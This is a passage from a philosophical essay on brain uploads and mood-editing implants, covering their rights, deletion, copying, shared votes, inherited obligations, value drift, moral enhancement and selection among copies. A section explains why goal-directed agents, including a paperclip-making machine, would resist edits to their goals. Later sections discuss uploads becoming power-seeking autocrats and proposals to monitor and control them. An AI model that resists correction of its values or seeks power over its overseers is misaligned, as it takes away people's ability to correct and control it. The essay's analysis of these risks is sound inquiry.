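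They also apply the idea of replacing a brain piece by piece to rights. If each artificial part contributed to the person's psychology exactly as the old tissue did and left her relationships unchanged, no single replacement would lower her moral standing, so the wholly artificial being at the end would have all her rights. The argument doesn't cover Ingrid, because her implant is meant to change her psychology. But she doesn't need it to keep her rights, since she can still suffer and make plans, and nobody thinks that unsympathetic people have fewer rights.

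None of this should persuade someone who doubts, as Seth does, that a computer model of a brain would be conscious. The substrate principle covers only beings with the same conscious experience, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky say it does not imply that a computer could have any. The doubter can answer Schwitzgebel and Garza's challenge by naming consciousness, which they accept as a relevant difference. They reply that nobody has shown that every possible artificial being would lack it. That is enough to defend their conclusion about some possible beings, but it does not settle whether Ingrid's upload, a particular program on one kind of computer, is conscious. Their argument does work against anyone who grants that the upload suffers but would still delete it because it is a machine.

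The doubter also needs to show that consciousness is necessary for standing. *Replication Ethics* (2017) treats this as fairly obvious, saying that emulations that were not conscious would presumably have no ethical weight. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are less sure, noting that philosophers have given little thought to sapient beings without experience because every person so far has been sentient. An unfeeling but otherwise perfect copy of Ingrid would have plans and object to being deleted. A Kantian might think it deserves some respect for this, but if only felt welfare counts, deleting it harms nobody.

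### The benefit of the doubt

Sandberg does not expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, and asks how they should behave in the meantime. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. Its rule, as BioEdge quotes it, is to assume that any emulated system could have the mental properties of the original and to treat it correspondingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg applied the same reasoning to humans, arguing that people who doubt that emulated humans feel anything, or deserve rights, should assume that they do.

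*The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) defends this kind of caution with a story about two pest exterminators who have nailed a building shut. One hears what might be knocking from inside, but the other wants to start the fumigation because the sound could have been the wind.

This kind of caution can persuade doubters whom the other arguments could not, because it only requires them to admit that they might be wrong, as Seth does. Suppose the director thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the upload is conscious, and that deleting a conscious upload is as bad as killing a person. The expected harm of deleting it is then a twentieth of that of killing a person, which is far too much to accept for a small saving in the pharmacy's budget.

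However, Sandberg's rule requires more than this calculation supports. Treating the upload just as one would treat Ingrid gives a one-in-twenty chance the weight of a certainty. In a power cut, the hospital might have to choose between powering the upload's only server and powering a patient's ventilator. Read literally, the rule makes this a choice between two people, but the doubter would be right to save the patient. Schwitzgebel and Garza worry about a similar case, in which a ship's passenger rescues a cute robot that is crying for help while a human stranger drowns. Bostrom mainly asks for easy and inexpensive precautions, which there seems little reason to refuse. Storing the upload's file instead of erasing it would cost the hospital very little.

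The rule's protection of the upload also depends on the laboratory having reproduced the workings of a brain that was certainly conscious. Ingrid's replica was not made that way. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024) reports general agreement that language models are not capable of subjective consciousness, even when trained to imitate a particular person. If the scan is poor, the upload might suffer from confusion or distress that Ingrid never had. Sandberg thinks people would have a duty to care for the brain-damaged emulations that early scans might produce. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against making any artificial being whose moral status is unclear. Their advice seems to rule out making the first human upload, since its status would almost certainly be unclear.

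### What human descent adds

A human origin does not seem to entitle an upload to more than other machines deserve, though some people will feel that it does. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some members have artificial brains and nobody, including those members, knows it. They think it would be a cruel mistake to lower these people's standing when the truth came out. If origins cannot lower a being's standing, it is difficult to see how they could raise it. An upload would also be inconsistent if it dismissed its silicon as irrelevant but claimed higher standing because of its ancestry.

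Ancestry might count on a rival view. Matthew Liao, quoted by McKeown in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, bases rights on belonging to a kind of being that typically has the relevant capacities. This explains why infants and people in comas have full standing. It could also support rights for a badly damaged upload, but only if copies of human brains belong to the human kind, which is the point in dispute.

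Human descent is more useful as evidence of what an upload needs and wants. It would give people good reason to think, for example, that Ingrid's upload wanted to see her daughter. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, accept that people could treat a very alien digital mind differently without discriminating unfairly, because its needs might be so different. They say this excuse does not apply to emulations of human brains. Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, expects uploads to have human desires and therefore to be upset if anyone treats them as slaves or second-class citizens.

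McKeown would add that a being's wants depend partly on its body. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that talks to thousands of others at once and is in love with hundreds of them. He cannot understand how she can still love him. McKeown argues that the more a being's physical form differs from ours, the harder it is to know its preferences, and warns against taking that difficulty as a sign that it has none. In *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, David Lawrence replies that a body is only a conduit, which may colour the signals passing through it but does not block them. Lawrence seems right that an upload could have standing, and McKeown seems right that its needs would depend on its physical form. Ingrid's upload, for example, does not need sick leave, but it does need electricity and protection from tampering.

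Those who create a mind can also have special duties to it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare them to parents, who owe their own child things they do not owe an identical child next door. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine the owner of a humanlike robot that cost $1,000 to build and costs $10 a month to maintain. The owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare this to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday to save up for a boat, reasoning that he has had eight happy years and that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to keep supporting him. If the upload is conscious, a hospital that commissioned it is in much the same position as the couple, and has to pay for the upload's upkeep or find it somewhere else to live.

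### Deletion, pauses and speed

Unlike a child, an emulation could be restored from a backup. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad because it may involve suffering and because it always ends experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation restored from last week's backup would lose only a week of memories, which Sandberg calls a partial death. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if one being split into five, killing one of the five ten minutes later would be less of a tragedy than the death of a unique person.

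*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) makes uniqueness central. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulated brain would be as revolting as murder, but deleting one copy among several might not be. This approach lets people decide how to treat emulations without first finding out whether they are conscious. However, uniqueness is also a reason not to burn the only manuscript of a symphony, and an upload pleading not to be deleted has a complaint that no manuscript has. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), some supporters of brain emulation believe instead that copies become distinct people as soon as they split, and that ending any of them is a death. How bad it is to delete a copy probably depends on how far the copies have diverged. Ten minutes of separate life is little to lose, but after ten years a copy would have its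 own friends and work, and a backup made before the split would restore none of that.

Cheap copying could also make deletion routine. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner could immediately replace a deleted mind with a fully grown copy of the newest edition, whereas a new human takes nine months to produce and starts life as a baby. Competition might therefore lead owners to create enormous numbers of mature minds that could live for centuries, but delete them young whenever a more profitable version comes out.

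An upload's running speed would complicate prison sentences. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain, so that one second on the clock lasts about 17 minutes for the upload. If a court sentenced it to four years by the calendar, it would experience four thousand years in prison. If the court went by the upload's own time, the upload would be free in about a day and a half. They suggest, without arguing for it, that subjective time is what counts wherever the length of an experience matters. This is plausible for pain and for the hardship of prison. It makes less sense for the part of a sentence meant to protect the public, because that protection would last only a day and a half.

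Running an upload slowly is a less obvious threat. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society. If the hospital saved money by running Ingrid's upload at a hundredth of normal speed, the upload would lose no subjective time, but a daughter who was forty at the start would be eighty within five months of the upload's life. Pausing the upload would separate them even more abruptly, and a pause that nobody ever ended would amount to deletion.

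### Living on someone else's computer

All these harms are possible because somebody else controls the machine. Anyone with access to it could erase an upload, alter it or copy it illegally without its knowledge. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) considers whether it is wrong to create a being in this position. He uses a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which a person is vulnerable to anyone who is free to withhold something that person needs to flourish and can get from no one else. Small children are vulnerable in this way until they grow up, but an upload might have an adult's mind and remain as dependent as an infant for its entire existence, without having agreed to it.

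Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child for a man called Balthasar. The child must carry an implant that lets Balthasar change its moods and personality or kill it instantly. Accepting would be permissible in a world of perfectly just people, but not in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that creating a vulnerable being is acceptable to the extent that others can be relied on not to exploit it, so the issue is which institutions would make ordinary, fairly selfish people behave well.

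Chomanski is sceptical of a central authority. A board that licensed the makers of uploads could fall under the influence of people with money or prestige at stake. Inspectors might do no better, and he cites studies in which mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. There is also little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the subjects of experiments. Sandberg has suggested that uploads should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing such a law would be no more trustworthy than the people it restrained. Voters could in theory hold the enforcers to account, but most know little about policy and might not care about uploads.

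His alternative is competition. Uploads that earned money could pay private agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if the service was poor. The agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated uploads, because those uploads would be potential customers. Uploads might also choose their citizenship, which would lead countries to compete for their taxes by treating them well.

The diagnosis is better than the remedy. An upload can only leave a bad agency if the owner of its hardware lets it communicate and move, and an owner who meant to abuse it would start by preventing both. The agency would also need access to the machine, which would give it the same power that made the owner dangerous. Shulman and Bostrom expect that mass copying could drive the wages of digital minds down towards the bare cost of running them, leaving nothing to spend on protection. Chomanski admits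 that emulated animals could not hire anyone, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That might work better for poor uploads too, although it relies on the courts, which are a central institution. He adds in a footnote that if an upload would be the same person as the original, people could arrange their protection before the scan. Ingrid would be wise to do this whatever she believed about identity, because she would still have a body and a lawyer when she negotiated.

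### Ten Ingrids and one vote

Dearnaley agrees that uploads should have human rights, but wants to stop people from multiplying their influence by copying themselves. His rule is "one upload, one vote", though it might be clearer to call it one vote per original human. Under this rule, all of a person's copies, and the biological original if she is still alive, must share one vote, one set of rights and one unit of moral worth.

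Suppose Ingrid lives in a town of 1,000 voters and makes nine uploads without damaging her brain. If all ten Ingrids had a full vote, they would hold 10 of the town's 1,009 votes. Under Dearnaley's rule, they share one vote, so each has a tenth and the town's total stays at 1,000. If seven support a new road and three oppose it, they might add 0.7 to one side and 0.3 to the other, or settle the matter among themselves and cast the whole vote for the road; Dearnaley does not say which. If the scan had destroyed her brain, the nine uploads would each have a ninth of a vote.

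Dearnaley's rule deals well with deliberate cheating. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a being that splits into a million people, votes a million times the next day, and merges again the day after. It would gain nothing under this rule. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power, arguing that human societies would adopt such a rule if humans could duplicate themselves.

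Dividing moral worth is much harder to defend than dividing a vote. If all ten Ingrids had toothache, Dearnaley's sum would count it as one person's toothache, but each of them would presumably object that her own tooth hurt no less. A vote can be divided because it is a share in a collective decision, but pain and the right not to be tortured cannot be divided this way.

Even for votes, the rule becomes less fair over time. After twenty years, the seventh copy might have her own career and political opinions, yet she would still have only a tenth of a vote because of a decision somebody else made before she existed. A thief could also cut Ingrid's vote to a tenth by running nine pirated copies of her scan. And if a deleted copy's share went back to the survivors, each Ingrid would gain a little voting power whenever another was deleted.

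Sharing money raises a different problem. If the ten shared a state income of $1,000 a month, each would get $100, which might be comfortable for the uploads but not for the Ingrid who has to buy food. If copying were cheap, giving everyone a full income would soon exhaust the fund. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying, such as quotas or a bond large enough to support each new mind. This seems fairer than the shared vote, at least to the copies, because the burden falls on the person who decides to make them.

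One reader of Dearnaley's essay doubted that fairness would decide the matter, since many past societies kept most of their members powerless. Dearnaley answered that this is too dangerous for advanced societies, because a few angry people with technical skills can do enormous damage. The reader replied that the authorities could switch off troublesome uploads. That is a good reason to settle who controls the hardware before debating voting rights.

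### Promises, debts and crimes

An upload might inherit Ingrid's obligations along with her memories. Sandberg asks whether a contract would bind both people if one signatory became two, what would happen to a marriage, and whether every copy would be guilty of crimes committed before the copying. *Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the case of an upload whose original agreed that it would work on a research project. If the upload no longer sees the project's value, must it carry on under a contract it never signed?

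Whether Ingrid's obligations pass to her uploads may depend on the kind of obligation. Debts are the easiest to divide, because the creditor is entitled to only one repayment, however many uploads there are. If the uploads inherit Ingrid's savings, they can inherit her mortgage in the same proportions, much as the law settles a dead person's debts from the estate. This works even if the uploads feel nothing, since companies have no feelings and can still owe money.

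A promise to work is different. The upload remembers making it and may be the only one who can keep it, which gives it some reason to try. But Ingrid could have resigned, perhaps after paying compensation. Since she could not have signed away that right for herself, she could not have signed it away for her successor either. The researchers would certainly have no right to delete an upload for resigning.

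Responsibility for crimes is even harder to settle. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke tied responsibility to consciousness of one's past actions, so an upload that remembered committing a theft would seem to be answerable for it. But Locke recognized that if memories could pass from one being to another, the second might remember doing something it never did. He could only trust that God was too good to let anyone be punished because of such a mistake. Brain scanning would make the mistake possible. Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that someone whose psychological connections to the person who committed a crime had become weak might deserve less punishment or none. A new upload would have very strong connections, so on this view it would deserve as much punishment as Ingrid.

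If a thief has been copied nine times and the original is still alive, it seems excessive to imprison all ten for one theft. If the original is dead, letting an upload go free would allow a rich criminal to escape justice by being scanned. A court could reasonably make the upload return the stolen money and bar it from work where it could steal again, because both measures protect other people whether or not the upload is the thief. Punishing the upload because it deserves to suffer for the crime requires more confidence that it is the thief. The upload must also be able to act on moral reasons, and one modelled without the brain's chemistry might not be.

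### Blame for what a hybrid does

Ingrid, who has an implant, made her own promises, so she has none to inherit. Her difficulty is that other people now influence what she does. For example, a patient might lie in pain all night because Ingrid, with her distress turned down, did not care enough to correct a mistake in his dose.

The closest familiar case is drunk driving. People blame drunk drivers despite their impaired judgement, because they were sober when they chose to drink. Ingrid is likewise to blame if she knew, when she chose the setting, that it might make her neglect patients. By midnight she saw no reason to turn her distress back up, but that doesn't excuse her, because it was predictable. If the manufacturer knew about the effect and hid it, however, she has a good excuse and the manufacturer is to blame.

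The implant in Chomanski's story is at the other extreme, because its victim does not know it is there and someone else controls it. If a stranger had used such a device to make Ingrid indifferent, the stranger would be to blame for what the patient went through that night. Many cases would fall between the two, with a doctor setting the limits, software adjusting the stimulation within them, and Ingrid able to override it from her phone.

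Bostrom and Yudkowsky, writing about AI systems in general, ask whether the programmers or the users should take the blame when one fails. They note that bureaucrats already hide behind procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody is to blame. Giving the user an override may not help, because an official who would be punished for using it wrongly has a strong incentive to leave it alone and blame the machine. Ingrid could likewise leave her implant on automatic and blame it for what happens, and a rule that excused her whenever it was on automatic would encourage her to do so.

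Blaming the implant would be pointless. It cannot understand why the patient's pain matters, so it is not a moral agent, and treating it as one would only let the people involved escape blame. Those people do not have to divide a fixed amount of blame between them. If the company knowingly sold a dangerous device and Ingrid used it recklessly, neither's wrongdoing makes the other less guilty. A court would have to divide the cost of compensating the patient, though, and for that it would need a record of what the implant was doing that night, which the company would probably hold.

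## How self-editing, copying and power could change values

Each time Ingrid adjusts her implant, she chooses the new setting using values that the last one may have changed. An upload could make more extensive changes, because its whole mind is data that someone could alter, though nobody yet knows which data to alter for a given result. Each change to an upload's values would also affect how it judged the next one.

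### The pill that Gandhi refuses

A simple argument suggests that good people would never edit away their own goodness. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would commit murders, and he judges that outcome by his current values. The same reasoning applies to any sufficiently intelligent agent that chooses its actions by their expected results, since it will usually get more of what it wants by protecting its present goals. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse an edit that made it lose interest in them, because fewer paperclips would result.

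This argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. A cruel man would refuse a pill that made him kind, because he would foresee that he would then act less cruelly. The argument also permits some edits, such as one that made Ingrid braver about acting on the values she already has. Occasionally an agent might even gain by giving up a motive. Suppose criminals know that Ingrid's upload would unlock the drug store for anyone who threatened her daughter. If the upload removed its ability to give in, and the criminals found out, they would have no reason to threaten the daughter. The edit would protect her in this way, but if someone threatened her anyway, the upload would let them carry out the threat.

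A bigger difficulty is that Ingrid turns down her distress because it hurts, and does not think of her implant as a pill that changes her morals. Surveys can show which traits people say they would change, but a person might edit any trait for comfort, sleep or success at work and give little thought to how the edit affects their conduct.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) shows how Gandhi could lose his pacifism through edits that each seem harmless. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made murder seem acceptable, even for $1 million. But he would accept the same payment for a pill that lowered his reluctance to murder by only 1%, because he would still be no danger to anyone and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving some lives. He thinks he can trust himself down to 95% of his original reluctance, so he plans to stop after five pills and $5 million.

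However, the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original's reluctance. He still does not want to be a murderer, but he finds the original Gandhi rather prim and would be content with 90%. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five points lower, he will take five more pills, then another five. Twenty decisions of this kind bring him to zero, with $100 million and no objection to murder. No Gandhi along the way accepts a change that he considers serious, although the first would have been horrified by the total. (If each pill instead removed 1% of whatever reluctance remained, a hundred pills would leave him with about 37%, so he would slide more slowly and never quite reach zero.)

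A Gandhi who could predict his successors' choices would see that the first weak pill led to the hundredth, and would refuse it as he refused the strong one. The example therefore does not refute the argument that Gandhi would refuse. It applies to people who judge each edit separately, as most people do with small decisions. When Ingrid lowers her distress before a difficult shift, she probably won't forecast her next twenty settings.

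Alexander suggests that Gandhi could keep the first $5 million safely by committing himself in advance. He could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a boundary a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that takes on special importance as a dividing line. But the 95% Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90%, so it helps if somebody else guards it. Ingrid, for instance, could ask a doctor to lock the lower part of the implant's range.

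An upload could store an unedited copy of itself and ask that copy's permission before each further edit, which no human has ever been able to do. The original Gandhi would then decide about the sixth pill. This would stop the slide, but the stored copy would have learned nothing since it was made and might reject changes that the later mind had good reasons to want. For the same reason, few people of sixty would let their twenty-year-old selves veto changes in what they care about.

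Even without a pill, people's priorities can shift within an evening. Alexander describes planning to stop playing a computer game at midnight, then allowing himself ten more minutes at a time until sunrise. Ingrid might promise to restore her distress at midnight and put it off in the same way. Keeping her promise would be harder than keeping to Alexander's plan, because she has turned down the feeling that would normally make her do it.

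### Judging new values by old ones

Hall warned in 2000 that when people revise their moral codes, they begin by making them fit their self-interest and common sense better, usually with poor results. On his theory of how moral codes evolved, "the codes are smarter than the people are", so a rule that looks pointless may be preventing something nobody remembers.

Hall's evidence is thin. He briefly mentions certain experiments with socialism, and there are obvious counterexamples, such as people who campaigned against slavery at their own expense. But those campaigners had to persuade others, who could object, whereas someone editing herself with an implant doesn't have to persuade anyone. Hall's prediction is also more plausible for feelings than for rules. Guilt and distress at other people's pain are among the feelings Ingrid would most like to be rid of, and they often make her act against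 her own interests. If she edits herself for comfort, she may well change as Hall predicts without thinking about ethics at all.

In a 2006 lecture, Hall explained why such a mistake would be difficult to detect. He used a simplified mind with two parts, like a chess program. A world model predicts the results of each possible action, and a utility function scores those predictions so that the mind can choose the best action. The mind can improve its world model by checking its predictions against what happens. It can't test its utility function in a similar way, because it can judge a new one only by the old one. If Ingrid's upload is wrong about a drug's safe dose, it can learn this when patients get worse, but no observation will show it that anything is wrong if it stops caring whether they do.

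Yet people's values sometimes improve. Hall points out that children start with a morality of "mine, mine, mine" and mostly grow out of it. He therefore looked for traits that would survive repeated self-revision because they are useful for almost any goal. He suggests that these include a love of knowledge and a long planning horizon, since a chess program that looks only one move ahead will take a pawn with its queen and then lose the queen. These traits might well last, but they do not make anyone good, and a murderer who has them is worse than one who lacks them.

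A better check may be to compare some of one's values with others. Ingrid might realise that she worries about patients who complain but neglects those too ill to speak, and use the concern behind the first habit to correct the second. Other people could point this out if she missed it. Either way, she must still have enough of her old concern for the criticism to matter to her, so she has reason to be most careful with the values that her other values depend on. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about whole societies in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. He says people are rightly wary of changing anything that much else is built on, and that mistakes about fundamental values would be the riskiest.

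### Making people good on purpose

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that humanity urgently needs genetic or other biological treatments to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and they call for research into them. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings, but modern weapons could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call "Ultimate Harm". Even if only a tiny fraction of people would want to cause such harm, a population of billions will include some of them, and traditional moral education probably cannot reach them all.

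Persson and Savulescu's case depends partly on the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. The bioethicist John Harris calls this claim absurd. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner carrying 290 people in 2009. Persson and Savulescu reply that almost any driver could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, whereas hardly anyone gets the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. Their argument is stronger than Harris's, though it does not show that editing people is the right response to the danger.

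Harris objects to biological treatments mainly because he fears they would take away people's freedom to do wrong. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that a person who cannot choose to do wrong cannot be virtuous, since there is no virtue in doing what one has to do. Education and upbringing, by contrast, give people reasons to behave well and leave the choice to them.

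Persson and Savulescu answer that enhancement would not threaten freedom on either of the main philosophical views of it. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, an enhanced person would be determined to do good more often, like people who are already virtuous, and we don't consider them less free. If freedom instead requires choices that are not fully determined, no treatment could guarantee good behaviour, because people's freedom would limit its effect.

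The first half of this answer is convincing, because Ingrid is not unfree just because she could not bring herself to rob a patient. The second half assumes that the treatment would leave the undetermined part of a choice alone. This may be true of a drug, but whoever ran an upload could perhaps replace any random element in the model with a fixed rule. Neither half addresses who decides. Ingrid would be using her freedom if she strengthened her own concern for patients. If a government did it to her, she might be grateful afterwards, but only because the treatment had given her the values by which she judged it.

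Supporters of moral enhancement would find it hard to avoid compulsion, because a voluntary programme would mostly attract people who already wanted to be good. A cruel man would refuse a pill that made him kind. In an earlier paper that Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu argued that if anyone ever developed safe and effective moral enhancements, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory. They also admitted that little of this kind was possible yet.

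The dispute later moved to an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and stops them from committing atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies taking away the rest. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the choice of trying to be good.

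The philosopher Tom Douglas defines a moral enhancement as one that can be expected to give a person better motives. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) points out that a treatment that only restricts a person's actions might not qualify, because the person could keep all their immoral motives and merely be unable to act on them. It also finds Harris inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters. Somebody could actually attach a God Machine to an upload, since the operators might check each decision before it took effect. This would make the upload safer to work with but would not improve its character.

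Harris also doubts that any treatment could be precise enough. Douglas suggested reducing violent impulses and aversion to particular racial groups. Harris replies that racial prejudice usually involves false beliefs, which education can correct. He adds that some strong aversions are part of morality, such as aversion to someone who has tortured a person you love. He calls this a "baby and bathwater" problem. If Ingrid reported her friend partly out of anger on the patients' behalf, a treatment that calmed her might have kept her quiet. Experiments can test how selective present drugs and brain stimulation are, but an editor would also need to know which of a person's hostile feelings help that person act morally.

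Persson and Savulescu agree that enhancement cannot replace moral reasoning, and say that effective enhancement requires it. Even if Ingrid were more altruistic, she would still have to work out which of two patients should have the last dose of morphine.

### Selection among copies

Copying some minds more than others can also change a population's values, even if nobody edits any of them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a future economy run by brain emulations, which he calls "ems". An employer who needs more workers can copy the most productive ones. Because competition would be strong, Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. They would be very able workaholics who loved their jobs and earned barely enough to pay for the hardware they ran on. Many would be "spurs", copies that work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire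 to a much slower speed. Hanson says that ems would reject many values that people now hold dear, but that most of them would think it good to be an em.

Arithmetic shows how quickly this kind of selection could work. Suppose a hospital chain employs 100 uploaded pharmacists. Ninety-nine are copies of Ingrid, and one is a copy of Viktor, who is equally competent but never reports anybody. The managers find Viktor slightly easier to work with, so in every round of copying his numbers grow by a factor 10% larger than hers. If each Ingrid becomes two, for example, each Viktor becomes 2.2 on average. The ratio of Viktors to Ingrids starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 in each round, so after *n* rounds Viktor's share is:

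1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 99)

After 10 rounds his share is still below 3%, and after 25 it is just under 10%. 1.1 to the power of 50 is about 117, so after 50 rounds his share is 117 divided by 216, or about 54%. After 100 rounds it is over 99%.

Every Ingrid is as scrupulous as the first, and every Viktor is as discreet. But if all the Ingrids would report a theft and none of the Viktors would, the chance that the pharmacist on duty would report it falls from 99% to 46% by the fiftieth round. Fifty monthly rounds would take just over four years. Hanson thinks an em economy might double in size every month or so, mostly because the number of ems would grow, so monthly rounds would be consistent with his estimate.

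A Schelling fence around each pharmacist's values would not help here, because nobody's values have changed. A remedy would have to control who gets copied, perhaps through quotas like those Shulman and Bostrom consider. Hanson warns that uneven limits on reproduction can favour whoever is best at evading them.

The effect of selection on a population's morals depends on who chooses the people to copy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asks why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He objects that Hanson often infers how ems would behave from how humans typically behave, while also saying that ems would descend from a tiny, hand-picked group. This is a strong objection to many of Hanson's details. It also makes the outlook for moral heritage worse, since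 people who serve without complaint are unlikely to expose their employers' wrongdoing.

Employers would still find a conscience useful in some cases. A hospital that kept losing morphine would pay for a pharmacist who reported technicians for stealing it, though probably not for one who reported the director. Selection might therefore preserve only the parts of Ingrid's honesty that suited her customers. That would require either scans of people who were honest in just that way or edits to Ingrid.

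Hall was more hopeful in his 2006 lecture. He expected that once machines helped to design their successors, selection would push them towards self-interest. But he cited Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the better players had more descendants. Populations of cooperators emerged despite the temptation to cheat. Hall described a "moral ladder", on which the most successful strategy is often slightly nicer than the average of those around it. The much nicer strategies at the top would fail badly in the populations at the bottom. Machines might climb faster than people if they published the code that sets their goals, so that others could check whether to trust them.

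The ladder works because cooperators benefit from working with one another. But Viktor's copies multiply because managers prefer them, so the Ingrids' cooperation makes little difference unless they can refuse to work for hospitals that replace them with Viktors. An upload would also find it harder than Hall's machines to publish its goals, because a copied brain has no separate file containing its utility function. Ingrid's upload could prove its honesty only by letting strangers inspect much of its mind.

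### Human minds with superhuman power

Some writers on AI safety hope that uploads would be safer than other machine minds because they would start with human values. Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that this confuses having human desires with caring about other people's. Stalin, for example, had human desires but cared little about other people's. People invented locks and police because they could not rely on one another to look after their interests. Most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but they also want things for themselves, and a faithful upload would inherit both.

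Societies can control selfish people partly because nobody is enormously more capable than everyone else. An upload might think faster than a human, copy itself, merge the copies and improve its own abilities. Dearnaley thinks these advantages could turn a criminal into a real-life evil genius, and might turn even a very moral person into a meddling autocrat. Uploads would also endanger one another, since someone who had upgraded themselves to an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against a rival with an IQ of 10,000 and Stalin's morals.

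Dearnaley argues that uploaded tyrants would not be satisfied with virtual palaces and servants, which would take little from other people, because tyrants also want security, admiration and control over how others live. He adds that they rarely retire because they have made too many enemies. He concludes that a society of enhanced uploads would need a legal system run by an AI that cared only about others and was at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. On this view, people would have to make AI safe before uploading could be safe, so they could not rely on uploading to make AI safe.

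A faithful copy of a selfish person would almost certainly be selfish. The evidence about power is weaker, because Dearnaley relies on the record of autocrats and admits that they may be a biased sample. People who fight their way to absolute power are not typical, and a laboratory could choose someone like Ingrid instead. But her conscience developed in a hospital where colleagues could contradict her and a court could punish her, and nobody knows whether it would last without those checks. Competition would also discourage caution. If Ingrid's upload consulted an unedited copy of itself before every upgrade, a rival that skipped this step would overtake it.

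One reader of Dearnaley's essay suggested editing, monitoring and controlling an upload until it was safe. Researchers would have complete access to the emulated brain, and neuroscientists already know a good deal about brains, so this might work better than it would on an unfamiliar neural network. The reader admitted that enslaving and experimenting on something like a human mind would be dystopian, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. Editing would also remove much of the original reason for trusting uploads, because after enough of it the upload would no longer be a person whose character anyone knew from experience.

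### Whether uploads could arrive in time

The hope that uploaded human minds might help people through the arrival of very powerful AI also depends on timing. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an author writing as djbinder concludes that uploads would probably come too late. Experts' dates for emulating a human brain start in the mid-2040s, and usually refer to a simulation that runs for a few seconds. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey of brain emulation, gives an optimistic estimate of the late 2040s and tens of billions of dollars for the first human model, but says it could take another 20 to 50 years and cost ten times as much. By contrast, djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

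Advanced AI could speed up the work, but much of it involves growing, slicing and scanning living or preserved tissue. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow, djbinder estimates that researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change with experience, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. Most of these steps must happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months. That is a long time if AI is improving quickly, and the estimate assumes an enormous industrial effort.

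The first uploads would also be extremely expensive. According to djbinder, each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour while running at no more than about five times human speed. Running Ingrid's upload for a year would therefore cost $175 million to $700 million. Neither a hospital nor an AI laboratory would pay that much for ordinary work, and djbinder doubts that emulations will ever compete with purpose-built AI. If this is right, Hanson's em economy loses its commercial basis. Dearnaley's superhuman upload also becomes less of an immediate danger, since anyone hoping to seize power would get far more thinking for their money from ordinary AI.

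Cost would matter less if uploads were much more trustworthy than other AI, but djbinder does not think they obviously would be. Researchers can already inspect language models and test them at length, while even a perfect copy of a trusted person might behave differently in circumstances no human has experienced. In djbinder's assessment, uploads have a plausible use mainly if governments agree to halt AI development for long enough to build them, and if uploads would then greatly reduce the danger. Both seem unlikely to djbinder. These are one author's rough estimates for the period around the arrival of advanced AI, and they are of little help in judging whether uploads would be valuable in a later, calmer age.

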